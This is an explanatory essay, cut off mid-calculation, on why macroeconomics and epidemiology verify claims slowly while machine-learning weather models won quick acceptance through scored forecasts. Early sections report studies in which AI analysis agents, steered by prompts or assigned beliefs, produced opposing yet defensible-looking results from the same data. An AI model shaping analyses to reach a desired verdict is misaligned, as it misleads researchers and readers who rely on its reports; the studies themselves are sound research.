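# Why macroeconomics, ecology and other observational sciences resist fast verification

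## What quick verification requires

Observational sciences learn mainly from records of what happened, because their subjects are too large or too slow to experiment on at will. They include macroeconomics, which studies whole economies, as well as ecology, climate science, epidemiology and much of geology. Verifying a claim or a model means finding out whether it is right, firmly enough to convince people who doubted it. This takes an afternoon in some fields and a working life in others. Researchers in observational sciences often struggle to find out which model is right. An economist can't rerun a recession with a different interest rate. Two rival models may both account for the past tolerably well, and the event that would show which is right may be ten years away.

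### Software and the analysis of existing data

A programmer can run a new function against a set of tests and learn within seconds whether it fails. Tests can miss faults, so a pass isn't proof, but each failure rules out a candidate program. Fa and Culjak (2026) build their argument on this point in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, which compares AI agents that write code with AI agents that analyse data. An agent here is a language model that runs programs, reads the output and picks its own next step. For the coding agent, each cycle of writing and running code works as a small experiment that narrows the range of programs that could still be correct.

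An agent with a fixed dataset has no such check. It can change which people to include or which variables to adjust for, and every version of the analysis will run without error. No version adds information from outside the dataset, so another analysis usually adds a possible explanation without ruling one out. A reanalysis can overturn a result by uncovering a coding mistake or people counted twice, but it can't distinguish between two explanations that imply the same pattern in the data.

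In a small demonstration, Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same 2017–2018 records from NHANES, a large US health survey. The question was whether vitamin D in the blood is associated with symptoms of depression, which a questionnaire scores from 0 to 27. They told Agent A to produce an analysis in which more vitamin D goes with fewer symptoms, and Agent B to produce one with no association. Both had to make only choices that an epidemiologist could defend.

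Agent A reported a change of −0.045 points for every extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the values compatible with the data under that analysis) from −0.068 to −0.023. Agent B reported a change of +0.0005 points for every extra 1 nanomole per litre, with an interval from −0.0050 to +0.0060. Per 10 nanomoles, that is +0.005, with an interval from −0.050 to +0.060.

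B's interval therefore contains A's estimate. The numbers are compatible because B's analysis was too imprecise to rule out the association that A reported. Only the verdicts conflict. The paper calls this a toy setup, and the prompts produced much of the disagreement. B was told to ignore the survey weights, which make the sample resemble the US population, and to adjust for little beyond age and sex. A was told to use the weights and make a long list of adjustments. Each agent could also try one more version if the first came out wrong.

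In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) assigned beliefs to AI agents without telling them what result to reach. On one question, half the agents were told to believe that immigration erodes support for the welfare state and half that it doesn't, and all were told to analyse the data rigorously. The two groups began with nearly identical results but diverged over ten rounds of modelling. At one point, two agents with almost the same negative estimate made different but defensible choices. One took the estimate as evidence that immigration lowers support, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for those. When the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no real link to welfare attitudes, a gap about two-fifths as large remained between the groups. Yet an AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports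 across four such questions, and panels of human experts passed 31 of 40 sampled reports by majority.

How much a belief alone matters is less certain. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) ran nearly 5,000 analyses and found only a modest difference between AI agents told that a hypothesis was plausible and agents told the opposite. Instructions to look for confirmation had a much larger effect. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between the most sceptical instructions and the most confirmation-seeking ones. Results can also diverge without any steering, as *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found in repeated runs with identical settings. Human analysts diverge too. In an earlier project that Bertran and colleagues cite, 29 teams used the same dataset to test whether football referees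 give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. The range of defensible choices in an analysis, and the range of results that follows from it, is called analyst flexibility.

### Five conditions

If more analysis won't settle a dispute, new outcomes have to, and how quickly they can do so depends on five conditions.

Quick verification requires many independent outcomes. An outcome is independent to the extent that it carries information that the others don't. A hundred diners who ate at a restaurant on the one night the chef was ill provide little more information about the kitchen than one of them would, while ten visits in ten different months reveal a good deal. The number of outcomes a test needs depends on how much the rival hypotheses' predictions differ, and statisticians calculate it by analyzing statistical power.

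Quick verification requires a short delay between a claim and its outcome. In a hotel shower with long pipes, the water turns hot half a minute after the guest turns the tap, and by then the guest has turned it again. With a five-year delay, few people get enough attempts in a career to learn from.

Researchers can verify an explanation much more quickly if they can intervene. When a lamp won't light, the owner changes the bulb. If the lamp then works, the bulb was at fault; if not, the owner can check the fuse. Someone who could only watch the dark lamp couldn't tell a dead bulb from a blown fuse.

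A prediction should not change the outcome it predicts. If a radio station warns of a jam on the bridge, drivers take the tunnel, the bridge stays clear, and the forecast looks wrong because drivers believed it. This feedback, called reflexivity, can also make a forecast look better than it is. Suppose doctors withhold treatment from patients whom a model classifies as hopeless. The patients die, and the model appears accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) formally describes models that still predict well after their use has made outcomes worse for a group of patients.

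Finally, rivals need to agree on a scoring rule, preferably before the results are in. If two friends bet on whether the summer will be hot without choosing a thermometer and a temperature, they can still disagree about who won after the summer ends.

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists what makes a task easy to check, and the list overlaps with these conditions. Wei is concerned with which tasks AI systems can learn, and his criteria are an agreed truth, fast checks, many checks at once, little noise and a graded score. He leaves out intervention and reaction, which are irrelevant to a Sudoku but matter when studying a patient or an economy. His example of a claim that is hard to check is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to test.

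Researchers have tested the vitamin D question this way. *Effect of Long-term Vitamin D3 Supplementation vs Placebo on Risk of Depression* (Okereke, Reynolds and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial that randomly assigned 18,353 adults aged 50 or older to take vitamin D or a placebo. The trial had thousands of separate outcomes, a real intervention and a standard questionnaire for scoring symptoms. But it was slow, with a median treatment length of 5.3 years, according to *Large Study Does Not Support Vitamin D Supplementation for Depression Prevention* (Nonacs, 2020). The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of depression in the two groups and equals 1 when there is no difference, was 0.97, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.09.

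*Effects of vitamin D supplementation on depression in adult women*, a review of trials, notes that the study enrolled people regardless of their vitamin D level, and that three trials restricted to people with low levels did report benefits. A large sample doesn't settle whether a result from one group holds in another, which is the problem of external validity.

Observational sciences do run experiments. Ecologists fence off plots of land, and economists assign places on training schemes by lottery, although they cannot assign recessions that way. Laboratory sciences can also be slow to get results. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compare a mathematical proof, which software can check in seconds, with a new material. Calculating the material's stability by computer takes hours and yields only a proxy, while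 trying to make the material can take months and produce a result that still needs interpretation. The sciences therefore differ in degree, both in how much of what matters they can test by experiment and in how long the answer takes.

### Fit, prediction and counterfactual

People who praise a model may mean that it fits past data, that it predicts what will happen, or that it is right about what would happen if we acted differently.

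A good fit to existing data is the easiest kind of evidence to get. If you test twenty factors that have nothing to do with depression, each at the usual 5% threshold, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one comes out "significant" is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) found 28 papers that each used the health survey NHANES to link a single factor to depression. When they treated the papers as 28 tests on one source of data and corrected for the number of tests, only 13 of the associations remained significant. The link with vitamin D, for example, lost significance when its p-value (the probability of a pattern at least this strong if no link exists) rose from 0.032 to 0.153. The other 15 associations may still be real, but their fit to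 the survey is weak evidence, because a search that wide would turn up some good fits by chance.

Out-of-sample prediction guards against over-generous fit by testing a model on data that played no part in building or choosing it. A model that passes has found a regularity that persists, but people still may not be able to use it to decide what to do. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model of heart disease built on the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one woman, a smoker on blood-pressure pills, the model gives a five-year risk of 11%. Changing only the pill entry to "no pills" lowers the predicted risk to 8%.

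She should not stop taking the pills. The likeliest explanation is that people on the medication had a history of high blood pressure, which the model left out, and that this history both led to the prescription and raised their risk. A factor that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome is a confounder. Its effect is easiest to see with an invented number. Suppose that people like her, who take the pills, would have a risk of 14% without them. The comparison then breaks down like this:

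observed difference (11 − 8 = +3) = effect of the pills (11 − 14 = −3) + difference between the groups without any pills (14 − 8 = +6)

The pills help, but the raw comparison makes them look harmful. More records of the same kind would make the estimates of 11 and 8 more precise, but they would never provide the 14, which is a counterfactual, because nobody observes the same woman over the same five years without her pills. In the notation of causal theory, the model estimates P(disease | no pills), the risk among people who happen not to take them, while the decision depends on P(disease | do(no pills)), the risk if someone takes the pills away.

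Identification is the argument that lets a researcher infer the second quantity from the first. Random assignment is the cleanest method because it reduces the +6 to zero on average. A researcher can also measure every important confounder and adjust for it, or find a natural experiment, an event that changed one group and left a comparable one alone. Adjustment assumes that no important confounder has been left out, and the data at hand can't confirm that.

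Vitamin D research has the same problem, and cause and effect may also run in reverse. Ducki, Jach and colleagues (2026), in *Vitamin D as a Lifespan Neuroimmune Signal in Psychiatry*, note that psychiatric symptoms may keep people indoors, worsen their diet and increase their weight, all of which can lower vitamin D. A low reading could then predict depression well even if supplements did nothing to prevent it.

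Acting on a prediction can also make it wrong. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients had done well because hospitals gave them intensive care, so a doctor who sent them home on the basis of a low score would have withheld the care that kept their risk low. A correct answer about an intervention doesn't guarantee good forecasts either. A trial can establish that a drug lowers risk on average even if doctors still can't predict which patient will fall ill.

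### Cheap analyses and slow outcomes

These difficulties are old, but analyses have become cheaper. In the experiments by Miao and colleagues, one agent's complete analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. At that pace, one agent working without a break would finish about 186,000 analyses in the 5.3 years that the typical participant spent in the vitamin D trial. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that producing a plausible paper used to take enough work to keep out some bad ones. AI has reduced that work, but checking a paper has not become easier to the same degree.

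Papers based on NHANES, a US health survey, are an early sign of the strain. Suchak and colleagues counted about four formulaic single-factor papers a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 in 2024 by 9 October. They inferred from the papers' timing and similarity that AI had helped produce them, but did not establish this case by case. *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026) reports that two large publishers, PLOS and Frontiers, have since stopped considering studies based on NHANES alone.

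AI agents can also help check results. Fa and Culjak want researchers to have agents try to break their own claims before publication. Miao and colleagues have agents run many plausible analyses of one question to see how unusual a published result is. When they compared the agents' results with an earlier study of immigration by human teams, 13.5% of the teams' analyses fell in the most extreme 5% of the agents' range. This is a good way to catch a result that someone picked because it was convenient, but it is less useful against a confounder that nobody recorded. For example, if low mood keeps people out of the sun, many honest analyses of the same survey may find that low vitamin D is associated with low mood, even if taking supplements would not help.

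## Machine-learning weather forecasts and their rapid acceptance

Meteorologists can't rerun a storm, but they learn within days whether a forecast was right, they can check forecasts across the whole world at once, and their forecasts don't change the weather. Under these conditions, machine-learning models went from a doubtful idea to daily use at a leading forecasting centre in about three years.

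The established forecasting method is numerical weather prediction. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites provide millions of observations a day but still leave large gaps. Forecasting centres fill these gaps by combining the observations with a recent forecast from a physics model. The result, called an analysis, is the best available estimate of the atmosphere's state at one moment. Starting from the analysis, a supercomputer solves equations for the motion, mass and heat of the air to calculate its future state step by step.

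Machine-learning models take over only that last stage. They start from the same kind of analysis but predict the next state from patterns in past weather, then use that prediction to predict the following state. They learn the patterns from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that researchers make by running one fixed version of a physics model over decades of old observations. Most train on about 40 years of ERA5, the reanalysis of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose physics-based forecasts are the usual standard of comparison.

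### From doubt to daily use

In *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?* (2021), Schultz, Betancourt and colleagues considered whether neural networks could replace the whole chain from observations to forecast. They thought it "not inconceivable" that numerical models would one day become obsolete, but only after several fundamental breakthroughs. They also reported concerns raised at a 2019 workshop in Oxford that nobody could explain how a deep network arrived at its output and that nothing forced that output to obey physical laws.

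The first competitive systems appeared a year later, according to Chantry (2026), who writes from inside ECMWF in *Modelling and monitoring the Earth System*. In February 2022 a model by the researcher Keisler came close to the main US forecast, and the chipmaker Nvidia released FourCastNet. Huawei's Pangu-Weather followed in November and Google DeepMind's GraphCast in December. During 2023 ECMWF began running outside models daily as an experiment. That October it also began publishing live experimental forecasts online from its own model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS).

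ECMWF made AIFS operational on 25 February 2025, which it describes as a first for a global learned model at an international centre. An ensemble version followed on 1 July. An ensemble is a set of slightly varied forecasts for the same period, and their spread indicates how uncertain the outlook is. At the launch, ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models on measures such as surface temperature. It kept its physics-based system running, partly because that system uses a finer grid, at 9 kilometres compared with 31 for the learned ensemble.

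NOAA, the US weather agency, launched three forecasting systems in December 2025. AIGFS makes a single forecast, and its developers built it by training GraphCast further on NOAA's own analyses. AIGEFS is an ensemble of 31 forecasts, and HGEFS pools those with 31 from a physics model. According to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, a 16-day AIGFS forecast takes 0.3% of the computing that its physics-based counterpart needs, and HGEFS did better than either of its component ensembles on most measures. The article is inconsistent about AIGEFS alone, reporting 18 to 24 extra hours of useful forecast in one place and skill comparable to that of the older ensemble in another.

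### How a forecast is scored

To score a forecast, meteorologists fix a quantity, a level in the atmosphere and a lead time, which is how far ahead the forecast looks. A common choice is the height at which air pressure has dropped to 500 hectopascals, roughly 5.5 kilometres up, because a map of it shows where the large highs and lows lie. The usual score for a single forecast is the root-mean-square error:

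RMSE = √(average of (forecast − outcome)²)

Root-mean-square error (RMSE) gives large errors extra weight because it squares each error before averaging. Four errors of 2 degrees give an RMSE of 2 degrees, while three perfect forecasts and one error of 8 degrees have the same average error but an RMSE of 4 degrees.

Weather centres check forecasts against both station readings and later analyses, because each has limits. Stations measure the air directly but are sparse over oceans and absent at most heights. An analysis covers the whole globe, but it is made partly with a physics model, so the check misses any error that the forecast and the analysis share.

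Ensembles need a score that rewards an honest statement of uncertainty. The standard one is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better:

CRPS = average of |X − y| − ½ × average of |X − X′|

Here y is the outcome, and X and X′ are forecasts drawn at random from the ensemble. If the temperature turns out to be 24 degrees, a single forecast of 20 scores 4, which is its error. An ensemble with half its forecasts at 16 and half at 24 also averages 20, but it scores 4 − 2 = 2. If the outcome were 20 instead, the single forecast would score 0 and the ensemble would still score 2. Over many days, the ensemble whose spread matches the real uncertainty gets the best average score.

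Weather forecasting quickly produces the many test cases needed to compare models. ECMWF starts a new forecast every six hours, about 1,460 a year, and each can be scored for many variables, heights and lead times around the globe. Rival models also forecast the same days, so a week of difficult weather raises both models' errors and largely cancels out of the comparison. If a new model's error is 2% lower on average, but the gap between the two models has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across forecasts, ten independent forecasts are too few to detect the gain, because the standard error of the average gap is still nearly 5 points. After 400 forecasts it falls to 0.75 points, which is small enough to detect the gain.

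### GraphCast and GenCast

Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) trained GraphCast on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017 and tested it on 2018. GraphCast takes the current weather and the weather six hours earlier as input, and produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute. They compared it with HRES, ECMWF's best single physics-based forecast, on 69 combinations of variable and height at 20 lead times. This gave 1,380 targets, with about 730 forecasts for each. GraphCast had the lower RMSE on 90.3% of the targets, and the advantage was statistically significant on 89.9%. Its error for the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure level was about 7% to 14% lower. Most of the targets on which it did worse were in the stratosphere, which had little weight in training.

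The 730 forecasts carry less information than 730 independent ones would, because each day's weather resembles the previous day's. Lam and colleagues reported smaller "effective" sample sizes for that reason. The 1,380 targets are not independent either, because a model that gets the temperature right at one height will usually get it right at the next.

A fair comparison also required both models to start with observations from equally far ahead. An analysis labelled 06:00 includes some observations made after 06:00, and at certain hours ERA5 includes observations from up to nine hours ahead, while HRES includes only three hours' worth. A model that started from those ERA5 analyses would already have information about the weather it was meant to predict. Lam and colleagues therefore used only the starting times at which both had three hours of later data. They scored GraphCast against ERA5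 and HRES against ECMWF's operational analyses, because HRES would have started every forecast with an error if scored against ERA5.

A year later, *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) compared 50-member ensembles from Google DeepMind's model of the same name with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on the weather of 2019. The model had a significantly better CRPS on 97.4% of 1,320 targets, and on 99.8% of those more than 36 hours ahead. Its spread was also usually in proportion to its errors, as it should be.

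Google DeepMind had run these tests on its own models, using past weather. ECMWF's live runs removed both weaknesses, because an outside centre issued the forecasts before anyone knew the outcome. *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) says that the developers' decision to publish their models let the wider community build trust in them.

### The upgrade test of 2026

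The same three ECMWF researchers also tested how learned models respond to a change in the data they start from. ECMWF was about to upgrade its physics model to Cycle 50r1. For the period from 21 January to 20 March 2026, the researchers ran the learned models from the new version's analyses and from the old version's, then compared the scores. The weather was the same in both sets of runs and only the analyses differed, so this was a controlled experiment of a kind that can't be run on the atmosphere itself.

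After the upgrade, the physics model's own forecasts improved. Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet were about as good as before, while GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and ECMWF's AIFS 1.1 got worse. Only those three had been fine-tuned, which means they were trained a second time after the long training on ERA5. ERA5 is based on the version of the physics model that ECMWF used in 2016, so its maps differ slightly from the analyses that a model receives in daily use. Fine-tuning on recent analyses corrects for that difference and produces the best forecasts, but it also makes the model depend on one version of the physics system. ECMWF had fine-tuned AIFS 1.1 on analyses that ended in January 2023. With the new starting data, GraphCast's forecasts became too cold over north-eastern Europe and Russia, possibly because the upgrade had changed the treatment of sea ice.

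To remedy the loss of accuracy in AIFS, ECMWF fine-tuned version 2 on trial data from the new cycle as well as the old analyses. It stopped running the four outside models in real time, partly because they had lost accuracy. Pangu-Weather and Aurora also don't forecast rain or snow, and the developers of GraphCast and FourCastNet had moved on to ensemble models. National weather services in Germany, Canada and the United States had also begun to publish forecasts from learned models that they keep up to date, and Ben Bouallègue and colleagues suggest this may have mattered more.

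A learned model's good record doesn't guarantee good forecasts after an upgrade, but two months of parallel runs were enough to detect the drop in forecast quality before the upgrade went live.

### Blurred forecasts and borrowed physics

One objection to these scores is that RMSE favours vague forecasts. Suppose a storm will bring winds 20 metres per second above normal to one of two towns, each equally likely. A forecast that picks one town is perfect half the time and wrong by 20 at both towns the other half, so its RMSE is about 14. A forecast of 10 at both towns describes a storm that can't happen, but its RMSE is 10. A network trained to minimise squared error will learn to blur its maps this way, and GraphCast's maps do get blurrier at longer lead times.

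Lam and colleagues checked how much of their result came from blurring. They smoothed each model's forecasts by the amount that minimized its error, and GraphCast still did better than HRES on 88.0% of the targets. GenCast largely avoids the problem because it generates each forecast by refining random noise into a possible state of the atmosphere. A single forecast is therefore as sharp as a real weather map, and only the average over many is blurred.

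At ECMWF, Magnusson (2025) compared how much six-day forecasts of the 500-hectopascal height vary over time in *Machine Learning in NWP*. The variation was 124 metres in the analyses, 121 in the physics-based forecast and 120 in AIFS, compared with 110 in an ensemble average, which is blurred. AIFS is therefore hardly smoother than the physics model at the scale of large weather systems, but it does smooth smaller features. Its cloud forecasts lacked fully overcast areas, and its rain map for Storm Boris in September 2024 missed the local structure, although it predicted very extreme totals for the region.

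The objection that AIFS depends on physics is harder to answer, because a physics model helped to produce both its training data and the analysis from which each forecast starts. Magnusson notes that the quality of the training data limits the model, and ECMWF is working to bring raw observations into the training. This dependence doesn't make the measured accuracy less real, but it does mean that ECMWF and NOAA have not adopted the full replacement that Schultz and colleagues considered, in which a model would take in observations and produce forecasts.

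Learned models can also reproduce errors in their training data. ERA5 understates the peak winds of tropical cyclones, so a model that reproduces ERA5 will understate them too, and testing it against ERA5 will not reveal the error.

### Storms outside the record

A learned model has only the storms in its archive to learn from, and few of those are severe, whereas a physics model's equations apply to a storm of any strength. *NWP-based deep learning for tropical cyclone intensity prediction* (2025) points out that global models are trained to reduce their error over the whole planet, which gives little weight to rare local events. The worry is greatest for gray swans, which Hakim and Agrawal (2026) describe in *Gray Swan Factory* as extreme events that are plausible but that nobody has yet observed.

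Researchers can test for this weakness by removing the strongest cyclones from the training data and checking whether the model can still forecast one. They can also create artificial storms. Hakim and Agrawal made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona (2022) until a weather model produced a storm with a path like Hurricane Sandy's (2012) and a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. Such storms are useful for emergency planning, but there are no observations to score forecasts of them against.

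Evidence from real storms is mixed. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that found substantial shortcomings in learned models, including one by Sun and colleagues on severe tropical cyclones. Most of that work examined single forecasts, so Chalumeau and colleagues tested the newer ensemble models on 178 cyclones of at least hurricane strength, from years outside each model's training period. For each storm, they measured how much probability the ensemble had placed around the storm's actual path. In 2025, FGN, a Google DeepMind model that came after GenCast, did better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms compared. The comparison excluded storms that too few of the forecasts had picked up.

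The learned models' lead was also larger near cyclones than over the whole globe. But their peak winds were too weak, even in the versions fine-tuned on operational analyses. The same pattern had appeared when Storm Éowyn crossed Ireland and Britain in January 2025. Magnusson reports that, two days ahead, AIFS placed the strongest winds more accurately than the physics-based model but forecast them at 33 metres per second, compared with the physics-based model's 46.

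None of these storms were in the models' training data, but they were not necessarily stronger than the storms that were. A model can forecast them well and still fail on a record-breaking storm, so doubt remains about how reliable the models are in those cases.

### Two hurricane seasons

Hurricanes provide a stricter test than global averages because the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) has a long-standing scoring procedure and publishes its own errors. It measures the distance between the forecast and actual position of each storm, and the error in its maximum wind. It converts these into skill, the percentage by which a forecast's error falls below that of a simple baseline:

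skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

For storm tracks, the baseline forecast uses only the storm's recent motion and the behavior of past storms. Its error also falls in seasons when storms are easy to predict, so comparing forecasters against it doesn't credit them for an easy season.

The NHC first used AI-based models in live operations during the 2025 season. Its science officer told the National Weather Service in an interview that forecasters had tested them beforehand. The NHC's *Forecast Verification Report* by Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) gives the official results. For 2026, Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives figures up to 6 September from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the NHC. The table compares Google DeepMind's model with the official forecasts, which human specialists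 write using many models.

| Season and region | Storm track | Maximum wind |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, Atlantic | DeepMind slightly better from 12 to 72 hours ahead | Official forecast better at 12 and 96 hours, otherwise comparable |
| 2025, eastern North Pacific | DeepMind better from 48 to 120 hours ahead | DeepMind the best single model to 48 hours, then behind regional hurricane models |
| 2026 to 6 September, Atlantic and Pacific | DeepMind better, by up to 30% at five days | About level |

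The samples are small. The NHC issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, many of them for the same few storms, and DeepMind's model arrived too late for the first two storms. *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026) reports NOAA totals of one hurricane in the Atlantic and ten in the eastern Pacific for the 2026 season. DeepMind's lead in track forecasting in two successive seasons is good evidence, but most of the 2026 evidence on hurricanes comes from the eastern Pacific.

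Other learned models did less well. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that ECMWF's model had lower track errors than the official forecasts in 2025 but essentially no skill at predicting wind strength. In August 2026 ECMWF added a correction to the output of the single-forecast version. The correction cut the intensity error to a third in trials on the 2025 storms, but the ensemble version still lacked it in the 2026 season.

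Forecasters also need successive forecasts to be consistent, which average error doesn't measure. If the predicted landfall jumps back and forth every six hours, officials can't plan an evacuation around it. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest track error overall, but its early forecasts jumped about, and Franklin thought the NHC had settled on the right track sooner. Since 2026, the NHC has included DeepMind's model in some of the multi-model blends its specialists consult, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, and the specialists still write the forecast.

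### Accuracy without an explanation

Forecasters accepted machine-learning models for their record of accuracy, on scores they had used for years to judge physics models. In *Development of Operational Verification Capability*, Shi, Bentley and colleagues test AIGFS with NOAA's existing evaluation system and call such standardised checks critical to building operational trust. The models' developers didn't have to persuade anyone of a new theory of the atmosphere. In Michigan Public (2025), Franklin says the models find patterns in historical records that are too subtle for a person to extract.

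An explanation was less necessary here because people use forecasts to prepare for weather they can't change. A mayor deciding whether to evacuate needs to know the chance that the storm will come. She can't steer the storm, so she doesn't need to know what the model would predict if someone did. Forecasters can also compare the model with the physics-based forecast every day, and the scores will soon show any decline in accuracy. Models of the climate decades ahead can't be checked against outcomes so regularly.

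Meteorologists would still like to know how the models work. Chantry lists explainability, extensive verification and robust estimates of uncertainty under the question of how to use AI in operations. In September 2025, almost seven months after AIFS had entered service, Magnusson was still investigating why it predicts large weather systems better than the physics model does. One possible explanation is that its smoother rain slows the spread of errors. Condensing water releases heat in heavy rain, and if a physics model puts that heat in slightly the wrong place, the error can spread until it displaces a whole weather system. AIFS may also have smaller systematic errors in those conditions. Magnusson did not decide between the two explanations.

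## Recession forecasts and how long it takes to find the better forecaster

A weather centre can score four global forecasts a day, but economic forecasts can be checked against new results only four times a year, because the US government measures gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the country produces) by the quarter. Recessions, the broad declines in activity that governments most want to predict, have come about once every six or seven years since 1945. Economists have still compared rival forecasts, but they have found no clear winner.

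### The contestants

Major central banks use at least one dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model. These models are structural, meaning they describe how the economy works and not only how its statistics have moved together. In Frank Smets and Raf Wouters's 2007 version, households decide how much to work, spend and save, firms set prices that they can't change at will, and a central bank sets the interest rate by a rule. Seven kinds of random shock disturb this economy. Economists estimate 36 of the model's parameters from seven data series, including growth, inflation and wages.

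Purely statistical models leave out theory. An autoregression predicts a variable from its own recent values, and a vector autoregression (VAR) predicts several variables from the recent values of all of them. A VAR with seven variables and two quarters of history has 105 numbers to estimate, so it can easily fit chance patterns in past data. A Bayesian VAR limits this problem by starting with a guess for each number and moving away from it only as far as the data support.

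The official forecast in these contests is the Greenbook, which the staff of the US Federal Reserve prepared before each meeting of its interest-rate committee. The Fed renamed it the Tealbook in 2010. The staff apply judgement and use far more data than the models do. The Fed publishes these forecasts five years late, so outsiders cannot start scoring them until then.

### A contest between poor forecasts

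Edge and Gürkaynak (2010), in *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, compared forecasts made from 1992 to 2004 by the Smets–Wouters model, a Bayesian VAR and the Greenbook. Governments revise economic statistics for years, so a model that uses today's figures for 1995 has an unfair advantage over someone who forecast in 1995. Edge and Gürkaynak therefore reconstructed the data available on each Greenbook date and re-estimated both models each time.

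Measured by root-mean-square error, which meteorologists also use, the DSGE model's forecasts were the most accurate for both growth and inflation at almost every horizon, although the Greenbook was better on inflation in the very short run. Earlier studies at the central banks of Sweden and New Zealand had also found those banks' DSGE models competitive.

But the best of three forecasts can still be bad. Edge and Gürkaynak also calculated R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for. It is 1 for a perfect forecast and about 0 for a useless one. The DSGE model's R² for inflation was 0.13 in the current quarter and roughly zero from the next quarter on. For growth, it stayed below 0.10. The Greenbook reached 0.48 for current-quarter inflation, but only 0.08 one quarter later. Someone who knew the period's average growth and inflation in advance and forecast those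 two numbers every quarter would have done about as well as any of the three.

*Do DSGE Models Forecast More Accurately Out-of-Sample than VAR Models?* (Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Rossi, 2013) added simpler models to the comparison and extended the period to 2007. For output growth, an autoregression did best one quarter ahead and the DSGE model did best two years ahead. For inflation, the order was roughly the reverse. Many of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The Bayesian VAR, the standard benchmark in earlier studies, was a weak one and often lost to a VAR with only three variables.

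Even the comparison with the simplest baseline, "same as last quarter", came out differently in the two studies. Edge and Gürkaynak found that the DSGE model predicted inflation better than this baseline at most horizons, while Gürkaynak and colleagues found the baseline better at medium and long ones. Both studies used the same DSGE model, but they covered different periods and differed in some details of the estimation.

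The ranking also shifted within the period, as the DSGE model gained on the autoregression in forecasting growth but lost ground in forecasting inflation. Giacomini (2015), in *Economic theory and forecasting*, notes that the model's accuracy fell after Smets and Wouters published it, and suggests that some of their modelling choices may have reflected the data they already had. A forecast for 1998 from a model designed in 2007 isn't fully out of sample, even if the researcher estimates the model using only pre-1998 data.

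*Evaluating point and density forecasts of DSGE models* (Wolters, 2013) compared four DSGE models on data from 1984 to 2000 and found that none was consistently the most accurate. The average of their forecasts was often more accurate than any single model's forecast.

### The recession that everyone missed

Gürkaynak and colleagues ended their contest before the financial crisis because they thought nobody could expect a model without banks or housing to forecast it. Edge and Gürkaynak included the crisis in a second comparison, which replaced the Greenbook with the Blue Chip survey of about 50 private forecasters. A year ahead, the models and the survey gave similar forecasts, which at first missed the recession and later failed to predict how deep it would be. The survey improved as each quarter approached, because forecasters could read monthly figures and news that the quarterly models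 couldn't use. The models also predicted deeply negative interest rates, because nothing in them stopped rates at zero.

In a VoxEU article, Wieland and Wolters examined forecasts around five US recessions. In the third quarter of 2008, just before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the average professional forecaster expected growth to slow and then pick up early in 2009. The models' forecasts were more optimistic. A quarter later, both sets of forecasts wrongly predicted that the worst had passed, while output was shrinking at an annual rate of as much as 6%.

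The models did better from early 2009. They predicted the recovery fairly well, and several of their forecasts for three quarters ahead beat the professionals'. Wieland and Wolters concluded that critics had no reason to single out DSGE models, because older Keynesian models and human experts had failed too. That is a fair defence against the charge that some other method was known to be better, but it is weaker as evidence for the models, because the recovery was a single event.

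Economists have since added banks and a floor on interest rates to many DSGE models. They made these changes to explain the 2008 crisis, so a revised model's success in explaining it is not a good test. Edge and Gürkaynak had anticipated such revisions and argued that the real test of the new models would be the first business cycle after their creation.

### Why the wait can exceed a century

The standard way to decide whether one forecaster's lead is more than luck is the Diebold–Mariano test. It takes two forecasters, A and B, and calculates the difference between their losses in each period. With squared error as the loss, the difference is:

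d = (A's error)² − (B's error)²

If B is better, d is positive on average. The test divides the average of d by its standard error:

test statistic = average of d / √(variance of d / number of periods)

A result above 1.645 is significant at the 5% level when the question is only whether B is better.

Consider two forecasters who are right on average and whose errors follow a normal distribution. A's errors have a variance of 1 and B's have a variance of 0.9, which makes B's root-mean-square error about 5% lower. Their errors have a correlation of 0.9, because the same surprises catch them both. Assume for now that the errors in one quarter are unrelated to those in the next. Then:

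mean of d = 1 − 0.9 = 0.1

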